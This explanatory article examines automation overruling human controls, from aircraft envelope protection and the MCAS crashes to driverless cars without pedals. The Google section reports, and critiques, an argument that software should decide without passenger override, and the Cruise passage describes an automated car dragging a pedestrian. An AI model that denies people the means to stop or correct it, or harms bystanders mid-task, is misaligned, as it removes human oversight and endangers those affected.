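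In 2022 the Swedish car magazine Vi Bilägare timed drivers as they did everyday tasks, such as turning up the heating, tuning the radio and dimming the instrument lights, at 110 kilometers an hour (68 mph) on a closed airfield. The drivers had time to learn each car beforehand. They finished in 10 seconds in a 2005 Volvo V70 with physical buttons, and the car traveled about 306 meters in that time. Among the newer cars, the tasks took longest in an MG Marvel R, which covered almost 1.4 kilometers in the 44.9 seconds the drivers needed.

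The layout of the screen mattered too. The same tasks took 13.7 seconds in a newer Volvo, the C40, which relies largely on a touchscreen, and 23.5 seconds in a Tesla Model 3. The test compared whole cars, so it can't separate the effect of a touchscreen from that of a badly organized menu. It also timed the tasks, not how long drivers looked away from the road. Still, a driver who needs four times as long to clear a windshield or change the temperature has more opportunity to miss something ahead.

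Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, changed its criteria in January 2026 to reward physical controls for five important functions: turn signals, hazard lights, windshield wipers, the horn and emergency calls. The ratings have no legal force, so manufacturers can still put these controls on a screen, but they can lose points that many buyers consider.

Potter reports in *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles* that rules China proposed in October 2026 would require physical controls for exterior lights, wipers and defogging. Neither these rules nor Euro NCAP's criteria would necessarily make the controls independent of electric power. A wiper stalk in a modern car usually sends an electrical signal, as a screen does, and the wipers themselves need a motor. A physical control helps the driver find the wipers quickly, but a door needs a mechanical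 release because people may have to open it after the power fails.

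## Aircraft controls that the automation can overrule

On many airliners, software can reduce a pilot's command before it reaches the control surfaces, or cancel its effect by moving another surface. A control can therefore lose its authority even when it is visible, powered and connected.

Two surfaces at an airliner's tail control whether its nose goes up or down. Moving the column or stick tilts the elevators, panels hinged to the back edge of the horizontal stabilizer. The stabilizer is a small wing that pilots and autopilots can also tilt to "trim" the aircraft, so that nobody has to keep pushing or pulling to hold the nose steady. It is much larger than the elevators, so if it tilts too far, a pilot can hold the column all the way back and still be unable to raise the nose.

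### Hard limits and soft limits

On Airbus airliners since the A320, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, which Airbus calls "normal law", the software's envelope protection prevents pilots from exceeding certain limits. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Beyond a critical angle, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. If a pilot pulls the stick fully back, the software allows a high angle of attack but keeps it below the critical angle. It also limits bank to about 67 degrees and the load on the aircraft to 2.5 times its weight.

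The limits on bank and load are related because the wings have to both hold the aircraft up and pull it sideways in a level turn. The load therefore equals the weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle. It is 1.15 times the weight at 30 degrees, twice the weight at 60 degrees, and about 2.6 times the weight at 67 degrees. A steeper level turn would exceed the load limit.

Boeing's 777 and 787 also use electrical signals, but their limits are generally soft. The controls get heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, and a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it. The 737 is an older design in which the column works the elevators through cables and hydraulics. It relies more on warnings, such as the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column when the aircraft nears a stall.

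The case for hard limits is that pilots in an emergency have little time and may be confused. An Airbus pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make. Without the limits, the pilot has only seconds to judge how hard to pull to clear the mountain without stalling the wing.

The argument for soft limits is that engineers set limits in advance and cannot foresee every emergency. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. A pilot about to hit the ground might reasonably use some of that margin and accept a damaged aircraft, but a hard limit prevents this. Hard limits also depend on sensors. If a sensor wrongly indicates that the aircraft is close to a stall, the software may restrict a pilot who is flying correctly.

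In practice the two approaches overlap. Airbus computers drop some or all of the protections when they lose too much data or power, and pilots can then exceed the limits. Boeing's approach is supposed to give the pilot final authority, but software on the 737 MAX could trim the stabilizer further than pilots could counter with the column.

### China Airlines 140

The conflict between elevators and stabilizer had already caused a crash in 1994, on an Airbus A300, which lacked the A320's electrical control system. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes China Airlines Flight 140's approach to Nagoya, Japan, on April 26. The copilot was flying by hand and, as the aircraft descended through 1,000 feet, accidentally pressed the switches for a go-around, a maneuver to abandon the landing and climb away. The engines sped up and the aircraft rose above its descent path.

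The copilot pushed the column forward to get back down. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and countered his push by tilting the stabilizer toward its nose-up limit. The harder he pushed, the more nose-up trim the autopilot applied. While the two roughly balanced, the crew could tell little from the aircraft's path about how far the stabilizer had moved.

The captain noticed the mode and repeatedly told the copilot to disconnect the autopilot. According to *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*, a synopsis by the German research group RVS, the autopilot stayed connected for about 40 seconds after that. When the captain then took over, the copilot's steady push no longer balanced the nose-up stabilizer. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

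According to FlightGlobal, the official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996) criticized the design of the flight-control computers as well as the pilots' errors and the airline's training. The operations manual explicitly told pilots to disconnect the autopilot in this situation. But pushing the column is the natural way to make an aircraft descend, and on some aircraft a firm push also disconnects the autopilot. On this A300, it did not in go-around mode. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification to change that, but China Airlines had not yet made it to this aircraft.

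### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s. The engines and their housings changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air Flight 610. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

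MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps, the wing panels extended for takeoff and landing, up. If the angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, then tilted it back once the angle had fallen. Boeing at first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that this was not enough at low speeds. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it as far as it would go.

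The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor gave a high reading in level flight, MCAS pushed the nose down even if the other sensor was working.

Boeing relied on one sensor because it had classified an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" failure, one that would reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. A "hazardous" classification would have required a much lower probability of failure. KNKT estimated the probability from about 250 aircraft flying 2,000 hours each. With two sensors per aircraft, that made one failure in a million hours of sensor use, though an estimate based on a single failure is very rough. This rate was acceptable for a major failure, which may occur once in 100,000 hours, but ten times too high for a hazardous one.

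The classification depended on how Boeing expected pilots to react. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and then trim the aircraft until they no longer had to hold the column. Its simulator tests included an unwanted activation of 0.6 degrees, but not the later limit of 2.5 degrees. Boeing also did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each in turn.

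### Fewer ways to stop the trim

Pilots of the 737 can trim the stabilizer electrically with a thumb switch or by hand with a wheel, and they can disconnect the electric trim motor with two cutout switches. On earlier 737s, they could also stop nose-down trim by pulling back on the column.

| What the pilot does | Previous generation of 737 | 737 MAX as first delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls back on the column | Stops nose-down trim | Does not stop MCAS |
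| Trims nose-up with the thumb switch | Overrides automatic trim | Overrides MCAS, which can start again five seconds later |
| Uses one cutout switch | Can stop automatic trim and keep the thumb switch | Loses both automatic trim and the thumb switch |
| Turns the trim wheel by hand | Works unless the air loads are too great | Works unless the air loads are too great |

Boeing bypassed the cutout that stops nose-down trim when a pilot pulls back on the column, because it would have switched MCAS off in the steep maneuvers the system was meant for. But pulling back is also a pilot's first reaction when the nose drops, so the bypass removed a protection that pilots could have used without thinking.

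The change to the cutout switches was less obvious. On the previous generation, one switch disconnected the automatic trim and the other disconnected the pilots' thumb switches. On the MAX, Boeing relabeled them "primary" and "backup", and either one cut power to the trim motor, disabling both the automatic trim and the thumb switches. The emergency checklist had always told pilots to use both cutout switches, so a crew following it would have lost electric trim on either aircraft. But on the older aircraft, a pilot who understood the system could have disconnected only the automatic trim and kept the thumb switches, which were the easier way to trim.

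Each time a pilot used the thumb switch, MCAS reset, and if the faulty sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. If each activation moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot moved it back only 1.5, the stabilizer would end each cycle one degree further nose-down, and the third activation would drive it to its stop. A pilot making short corrections could therefore end up worse off than one who never touched the switch, because without a reset MCAS would have activated only once.

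Pilots had no way to learn this, because Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, left MCAS out of the crew manual and out of the training on differences from earlier 737s. Boeing reasoned that the system worked in the background and that crews would not expect to encounter it in normal operation.

### Lion Air 610

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had probably miscalibrated it, and KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, could not confirm that the mechanic had tested it properly after installation.

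The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening as Flight 043. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off and did not stop. He compared the instruments, decided his own were wrong and gave control to the copilot. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and the copilot said the column was too heavy to hold back. A third pilot traveling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain saw that the stabilizer was moving by itself and used the cutout switches, about three minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began. When he switched the power back on, the nose-down trim returned, so he cut it off again. The crew flew the rest of the way using the trim wheel.

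In Jakarta the captain reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. He did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches, so the mechanics had little reason to suspect the new sensor, and the next crew had no warning.

That crew took off as Flight 610 the following morning. The stick shaker started again and the two pilots' instruments disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain pulled on the column within two seconds, as Boeing had expected, but did not use the thumb switch until MCAS had finished. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. He asked for the flaps again, and extending them kept MCAS from working. About two and a half minutes later the flaps came back up, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS began activating again.

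KNKT's timeline lists 21 of them over the next five minutes or so. The captain countered them with the thumb switch and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet, while the copilot looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it aloud. That checklist was a reasonable choice given the warnings they had, but it did not deal with the trim. An alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped. Boeing had meant every MAX to have this alert, but the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. Boeing had known about the error since 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

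The captain then asked the copilot to take over. He did not explain how often he had been trimming, and KNKT could not determine why. At that point the cockpit trim indicator read 5.4 units, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Length of nose-down trim | Trim afterwards | Copilot's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | Not given |
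| 39 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

In that minute the copilot trimmed nose-up for about ten seconds in total, against more than 20 seconds of nose-down trim. His pull reached 103 pounds. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, and only briefly with both hands. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

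### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin telling pilots how to respond to unwanted nose-down trim. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 therefore had information that the Lion Air crews had lacked. They used the cutout switches but could not regain control.

On March 10, 2019, shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The captain's stick shaker started. The crew engaged the autopilot, which disconnected after about half a minute. With the flaps up and the pilots flying by hand, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots trimmed partway back, MCAS activated again, and they partly corrected that too. Then they moved the cutout switches. The next automatic command had no effect on the stabilizer, which shows that the switches worked.

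The stabilizer was still too far nose-down, and the cutout had also disabled the thumb switches. The pilots could now move the stabilizer only with the trim wheel, which turns a long screw that tilts it. The copilot tried the wheel and said it was not working. Investigators have found no sign of a broken mechanism. The air was probably pressing on the stabilizer too hard for him to turn the wheel.

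The pilots had left the engines close to takeoff power, and the aircraft had exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Air loads rise with the square of speed, so they are almost twice as great at 340 knots as at 250. Both pilots were also pulling back on the column to keep the nose up. This raised the elevators, which increased the load on the stabilizer and made the trim wheel harder to turn. To turn it, they would have had to let go of the column for a moment, which would have let the nose drop. Boeing's manuals for much older aircraft had described a way to do this in stages, easing off the column to turn the wheel and then pulling up again, but this method takes height, and the crew had little to spare.

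About two and a half minutes after using the cutout switches, the crew apparently turned the power back on. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up trim commands. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

### The dispute about the crews

Investigators agree that MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a false reading, but disagree about how much the crew's actions mattered. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) is the official report on Flight 302 by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB). According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the bureau concluded that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. The NTSB disagreed, and listed the crew's response, their handling of the engines and the airline's training as critical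 factors.

Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that "appropriate crew management" under existing procedures would have let the pilots recover. Boeing's bulletin said pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the cutout switches. If the crew had first trimmed all the way back and reduced power, they would not have needed to turn the trim wheel against such heavy loads.

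The French investigation agency, the BEA, also wanted more analysis of the pilots' performance. According to BEA (2023), it and the NTSB asked for changes to the draft, were not satisfied with the result, and asked the Ethiopian bureau to attach their comments to the final report. When the bureau did not include them, the NTSB published its own comments, a step that NTSB (2022) called unusual.

The two sides also disagree about the equipment. The Ethiopian draft questioned whether the pilots' electric trim had worked properly. According to AirlineRatings, the NTSB objected that the evidence showed it working as intended. The NTSB attributed the false reading to an object, probably a bird, that had knocked the vane off the sensor. It also called the bureau's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent airlines the information four months before the crash. But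 Aviation Week notes that regulators had ordered airlines to pass on instructions, not to give pilots formal training.

None of these agencies was entirely detached. The NTSB took part on behalf of the country that designed and built the aircraft, and the Ethiopian government owns the airline. Their technical arguments therefore have to be judged on their merits, and the NTSB's point about trimming before using the cutout switches is sound. But the fact that a crew could have recovered does not make the design acceptable, because a manufacturer has to plan for how ordinary crews behave when several warnings go off at once. Of the three crews known to have faced this fault, only one landed safely, and it had a third pilot to help.

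The NTSB had itself questioned Boeing's assumptions. In September 2019 it made seven recommendations to the FAA based on its examination of the original safety assessments (NTSB, 2019). KNKT criticized the Lion Air crew's communication and the copilot's repeated difficulties in training, but still concluded that the aircraft's design should not have allowed the situation to arise.

### What the redesign restored

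Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing described three changes to MCAS in its statement on the Lion Air report. MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and could never move the stabilizer farther than pilots could counteract with the column. Boeing also updated the crew manuals and pilot training.

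In the last of these changes, Boeing limited MCAS so that pilots can again keep the nose up by pulling back on the column, even though this may not switch MCAS off. They no longer have to find the right switch or turn a wheel against heavy air loads to keep control.

Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. MCAS can safely turn itself off when this happens because the 737 MAX can fly without it. An aircraft that always depends on its protections needs them to keep working when a sensor is faulty, so designers often use three sensors, which allows the software to ignore one that disagrees with the other two.

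### Qantas 72

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air-data units began producing brief, false spikes in its readings. Two minutes later, despite having three sources of data, the flight-control computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the aircraft down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

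The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first this seemed to have no effect. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and everyone survived.

The ATSB's interim report found that the other two units had worked correctly throughout. The software was supposed to ignore a sudden jump in one unit's reading by using the previous value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the software could accept it as real. The computers then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not close to stalling.

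The ATSB says Airbus redesigned the software so that false data from one unit could not have this effect. Investigators never learned why the unit produced the spikes. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the bureau's finding that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. A pilot who met the fault would have had almost no time to respond, so an override that depended on the captain's reactions could not have prevented injuries in the first two seconds.

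### The Hudson landing and the stalls nobody counts

Envelope protection can also help a crew in an emergency. On January 15, 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) is the official accident report.

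Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. AIN (2010), an aviation news service, reported that investigators concluded this improved the outcome. The unit kept the flight controls in normal law, with all their protections, including the one against stalling. Without it, losing the engines might also have meant losing those protections, because the engines drive the main generators.

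The stall protection mattered because the aircraft was flying slower than Sullenberger intended. Before touching down, a pilot normally raises the nose to slow the descent, a maneuver called the flare. Sullenberger pulled the stick back to do this, but the software reduced the effect of his command. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states that the protection "inhibited the flare". The aircraft hit the water hard enough to damage the rear fuselage, and water entered the cabin.

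The investigators' assessment was more mixed. A pilots' forum thread, *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, quotes their report. The software held the nose down at an angle of attack between 13 and 14 degrees at touchdown, about 3.5 degrees below the maximum of 17.5 for the aircraft's weight and configuration. But the investigators noted that the protection let Sullenberger pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. A stall just above the river could have made the aircraft hit the water much harder.

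It is hard to say whether he would have done better without the protection. With full authority, he might have used the remaining 3.5 degrees for a softer landing, or he might have pulled too far, since he was under heavy stress and had no engines to recover with. The NTSB did not ask Airbus to remove the protection. Airbus's training had not covered the fact that the software could weaken pilots' stick commands. The NTSB found that pilots would understand the aircraft better if they learned this, and recommended adding it to their ground training.

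Investigators looked closely at the protection only because the flight ended in an accident. If the same software stops a tired pilot from stalling on an ordinary approach, or stops a pilot from overloading the wings while pulling hard to avoid another aircraft, the aircraft lands and nobody writes an accident report. Accident reports therefore record the harm that protections do fairly well, but the harm they prevent very poorly.

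Nobody died on Qantas 72, so if the protections prevented even one fatal stall in those 28 million flight hours, they did more good than the harm caused on that flight. They probably did prevent one, but the accident record cannot prove it. Airlines could pool flight recorder data to count how often the protections engage, but this would not show how many accidents they prevented, because many pilots would have noticed the problem and recovered by themselves.

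Comparing the accident rates of Airbus and Boeing aircraft would not settle the argument about hard and soft limits either, because the fleets differ in age, routes, airlines, training and many other design features. MCAS is also poor evidence against hard limits in general, since it was added to make the 737 MAX handle like older 737s and pilots did not know it was there. The two crashes are much stronger evidence against letting software, relying on one sensor, move the stabilizer so far that pilots cannot counteract it with the control column.

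## Driverless cars without steering wheels or pedals

A passenger in a Zoox has no steering wheel or pedals, whereas a pilot still has a stick to pull even when software weakens the pilot's commands. The passenger can stop the car only by sending a request to its software or to remote staff. In July 2026, American regulators approved paid rides in these cars without deciding how such requests should work.

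### What replaces the driver's controls

The automated driving system (ADS) sends electronic commands to the steering, motor and brakes. It should also recognize when it can't continue and bring the car to a safe state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. The car could stop in a parking space, at the side of the road or, if it can go no farther, in its current lane.

A passenger can ask the automated driving system to stop, typically by pressing a button on a screen. Like an elevator's floor button, this only sends a request, and the system determines when and where the car stops.

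When an automated driving system (ADS) cannot determine what to do, it can request remote assistance from staff outside the car. An assistant might look through the car's cameras and confirm that a traffic signal has lost power, while the ADS continues to steer and brake. In remote driving, a person operates the car over a wireless link, so even a short delay can be dangerous. A 2025 NHTSA letter let Zoox give free demonstration rides for a year, but permitted remote driving only for short jobs such as recovering or repositioning a car.

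Police and fire crews can wave down the driver of an ordinary car, or get in and move it if it is empty. If a car has no manual controls, they need to know a procedure and contact the company. Zoox has written an emergency response guide, a rescue sheet and training material for first responders, but a crew called in from a neighboring town may never have seen them. The documents are in the public file for NHTSA (2026), the notice that granted Zoox's commercial exemption.

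### From the request to the safe state

A passenger's request has to pass through several steps before anyone can get out, and each can fail for a different reason.

| Step | What it depends on | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger asks to stop | A screen, phone or voice link | Passenger can't find the button, or the phone is dead |
| ADS accepts the request | Working software | The same fault that alarmed the passenger |
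| Car reaches a place to stop | Sensors and free space | Smoke, heavy traffic or a closed road |
| Car brakes and stays put | Electric power and brake actuators | A power failure |
| Passenger gets out | A door that opens | A latch without power, or traffic beside the car |

At 25 miles per hour, the limit for Zoox's cars in San Francisco under the 2025 letter, a car that brakes at half the force of gravity stops in a little over two seconds and about 13 meters. If the ADS first drives another 200 meters to an empty stretch of curb, the passenger waits about 18 seconds longer. That is a long time for a passenger who smells smoke, though it hardly matters to one who has changed their mind about the destination.

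A fault in the automated driving system (ADS) itself is harder to deal with, because a button in the car that only sends a message to the ADS may fail along with it. An elevator's stop switch works whatever the control computer is doing.

Under Zoox's 2025 terms, a passenger could explain a problem to an assistant, who could tell the car to stop. Passengers could speak to the company's remote supervision center at any time, and Zoox could operate the cars only when a trained assistant was on duty, paying attention and ready to make each car stop, stay stopped or pull over. If a car got stuck after stopping, Zoox had to have staff available to travel to it, take control and move it somewhere safe.

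Unlike a button, an assistant can ask what is wrong and choose a suitable response, but this requires a working connection. The letter required Zoox to report every loss of contact with its operations center that lasted more than 15 seconds. At 45 miles per hour, the highest speed the letter allowed around Las Vegas, a car travels about 300 meters in 15 seconds.

Passengers in a robotaxi run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, can tap "Pull over" in the app or on a screen in the car. The car then keeps driving until it finds a safe place nearby to stop. Passengers can also call support staff. Waymo's current cars keep their steering wheels and pedals, so the company does not need an exemption like Zoox's, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. But Waymo does not let riders sit in the driver's seat, so the controls make little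 difference to what a passenger can do. They are there for Waymo's staff and for emergency crews.

Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The company's one-sentence public answer to NHTSA's questions about the car does not explain how a passenger can stop it.

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but not always. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software did not recognize that she was underneath, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

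### Google's objection to passenger controls

In November 2015 Google, whose self-driving car project later became Waymo, asked NHTSA how the federal safety standards applied to a car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. According to the agency's reply the following February (NHTSA, 2016), Google believed that its software would consistently make the best decisions for the safety of passengers and other road users. It worried that passengers who had controls might try to override those decisions and make the car less safe. Fortune (2016) described the worry as people being tempted to use controls if they had them.

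Google applied the argument to turn signals and headlights as well as steering and brakes. It was even concerned that passengers might act on information the car gave them about what it was doing.

Removing the controls would be justified if the software always chose best, but software can drive better than most people on average and still be wrong on some of the occasions when a passenger wants to intervene. Passengers are more likely to want to intervene when something looks wrong, so those occasions are not a random sample of driving. The argument therefore depends on how often passengers are right to be alarmed, which can't be determined from Google's belief about its software.

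The objection also applies more strongly to a steering wheel than to a control that asks the car to pull over. A passenger who grabs the wheel replaces the software's judgment about where the car should go, while a request to pull over interferes much less because the software still chooses the place and carries out the maneuver.

NHTSA accepted part of Google's case. It agreed to treat the software as the car's "driver" and confirmed that no federal standard expressly required a steering wheel. But the brake standard required the main brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control", and NHTSA noted that the software had no feet or hands. The agency could interpret its rules but not contradict their plain words, so Google would have to wait for a new rule or apply for an exemption.

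Other rules required controls to be within the driver's reach and warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA was willing to interpret "driver" as the software, but it had no procedure to test what a computer could reach or see.

According to the Los Angeles Times article *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016), California's motor vehicle department had published draft rules two months earlier that would have required self-driving cars to have a steering wheel and a human driver ready to take over.

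### The proposal to drop the brake pedal

NHTSA proposed changing the brake standard on June 26, 2026, more than ten years after its letter to Google. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that only vehicles with manual driving controls would still need a brake pedal and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. In other vehicles, onboard systems would have to apply the brakes. The proposal would rule out a car that can brake only when it receives an outside signal and so could not stop if it lost its connection.

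All cars would still have to stop within the same distances. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the measurement starts when a foot presses the brake pedal or, in a car without one, would start when the ADS sends the electronic command. Neither test includes the time a human driver or the ADS takes to notice a hazard.

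The test therefore shows that a car can stop when commanded, but not that the ADS will give the command when it should. NHTSA acknowledges this and says it is developing separate requirements for how these cars perform in real traffic. On the day it proposed the brake rule, the agency withdrew a plan for a voluntary program in which companies would have reported more about their vehicles in return for possible exemptions, having concluded that few would take part. The National Safety Council had wanted the program to be mandatory.

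NHTSA makes a narrower case than Google for removing the brake pedal, arguing that a passenger could press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the ADS. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* objects that the proposal leaves passengers dependent on the software if something goes wrong. Both points are reasonable. A child who kicks the pedal on a fast road could cause a rear-end collision, but a passenger could also use it to brake if the ADS failed to notice a stopped truck. The passenger would have to be watching the road, and half of the seats in a Zoox face backward.

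The agency has moved further from Google's position on information for passengers. The proposal would require the brake warning light to be visible from every seat, because passengers need to know about a brake fault to decide whether and how to use the car. They can refuse to get in or ask to get out at the next stop, even though they can't repair the brakes or press a pedal.

In a footnote to the proposal, NHTSA says it "is taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to direct the car to stop, or how the ADS should respond. For now it would rely on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls, and it may deal with the question later in performance standards for the ADS.

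The agency has a reason to wait, since a rule written now could require a button that turns out to work badly. But it normally uses its defect powers after a design has reached the road, so passengers may discover the problems first. Companies could also give similar buttons different effects. One might stop the car in its lane while another sends it to the next exit, and someone who uses both services could easily make a mode error.

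### The motor vehicle administrators' objection

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state and provincial licensing officials and police administrators in the United States and Canada, opposed the change. In comments filed on August 26, 2026, AAMVA (2026) asked NHTSA to keep manual brake controls so that passengers and first responders could use them in emergencies. It also asked the agency to decide how a passenger's stop control would work with the car's own braking before dropping the pedal requirement.

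AAMVA agreed that no car should depend entirely on remote braking. It went further than NHTSA by asking that every car have controls inside that could start the braking, with manual controls taking priority in an emergency. It also said that anyone who operates a car remotely should hold a suitable driving license.

The letter is right that NHTSA has put off an important question. Under the proposal, a passenger's stop control would not count as part of the main brake or the parking brake, so the brake standard would not test it, and a company could meet the standard with a stop button that did not work.

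AAMVA's case for keeping the pedal itself is weaker. Its letter cites no incident in which a pedal would have helped and does not explain how the car would distinguish an emergency from a prank. It also treats passengers and first responders together, although their needs differ. A brake pedal could help a passenger who needs to stop a moving car, but it would not help a firefighter move a car that is blocking a hydrant.

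NHTSA would keep the requirement that the parking brake hold by mechanical means alone, so that a loss of power can't release it, and that it hold the car for five minutes on a 20 percent slope. This protects people from a runaway car. But if the car loses power with the brake on, a crew can't push it aside unless the manufacturer has provided a release that they can find.

NHTSA maintains that the new rule would cut costs "without detriment to vehicle safety". That may be true of stopping distances, which would not change, but the claim is harder to defend for emergencies in which the automated driving system has failed, because the agency has not yet said what a passenger or firefighter should be able to do in them.

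### Zoox's exemption

American manufacturers certify their own cars, and Zoox at first declared that its vehicle met all the federal standards instead of asking for permission to leave out the controls. NHTSA inspected two of the cars and reported several apparent violations in December 2024, according to the agency's summary of the investigation. Zoox replied that it had read the standards reasonably and in good faith, but recognized that the agency considered some hand and foot controls compulsory. In August 2025 NHTSA let the company carry the public free of charge, on condition that it cover or remove any statement that the cars met all the standards.

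The commercial exemption followed on July 30, 2026. It lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, and covers parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, mirrors and windshield wipers. Cruise had applied for an exemption for a shuttle called the Origin but, according to Levin, never received one.

To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, was confident about the equipment that replaced the required parts, but The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* quotes him as adding, "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately." The finding therefore does not prove that Zoox's software drives as safely as a person.

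NHTSA has attached conditions to the exemption to deal with that uncertainty:

- Zoox must report crashes and cases in which a car stops inappropriately on the road.
- Its remote operators must all be in the United States.
- It must publish maps of the areas where the cars operate.
- It may not sell the cars to the public.
- NHTSA can change the operating terms as the technology develops, and can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems.

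In March, the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) said that NHTSA could change the exemption's terms by letter and would make the letters public. This lets the agency respond to a problem faster than it could rewrite a standard. Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026) warns that the government could base its standards on the technology of one favored company. Groups representing cyclists and people with disabilities supported the exemption, while transport workers' unions opposed it.

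Zoox also needs permission from some states. It planned to start charging passengers in Las Vegas in August, but in California it still needed permits from two agencies.

The earlier demonstration terms, which expired on August 4, 2026, were in some ways more specific about passengers. They barred children under eight and required anyone under 18 to ride with an adult. Zoox had to report within five business days if a car stopped in a traffic lane and could not resume driving for more than two minutes without outside help. The terms did not specifically require Zoox to report when a car ignored a passenger's request to stop or carried it out late, although this would be among the most useful information about a car without a brake pedal.

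### Smoke, sirens and first responders

In a July 2026 letter, Morrison told companies to "immediately focus" on what the agency called "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Robotaxis had also driven around stopped school buses, entered construction zones and frozen at busy intersections.

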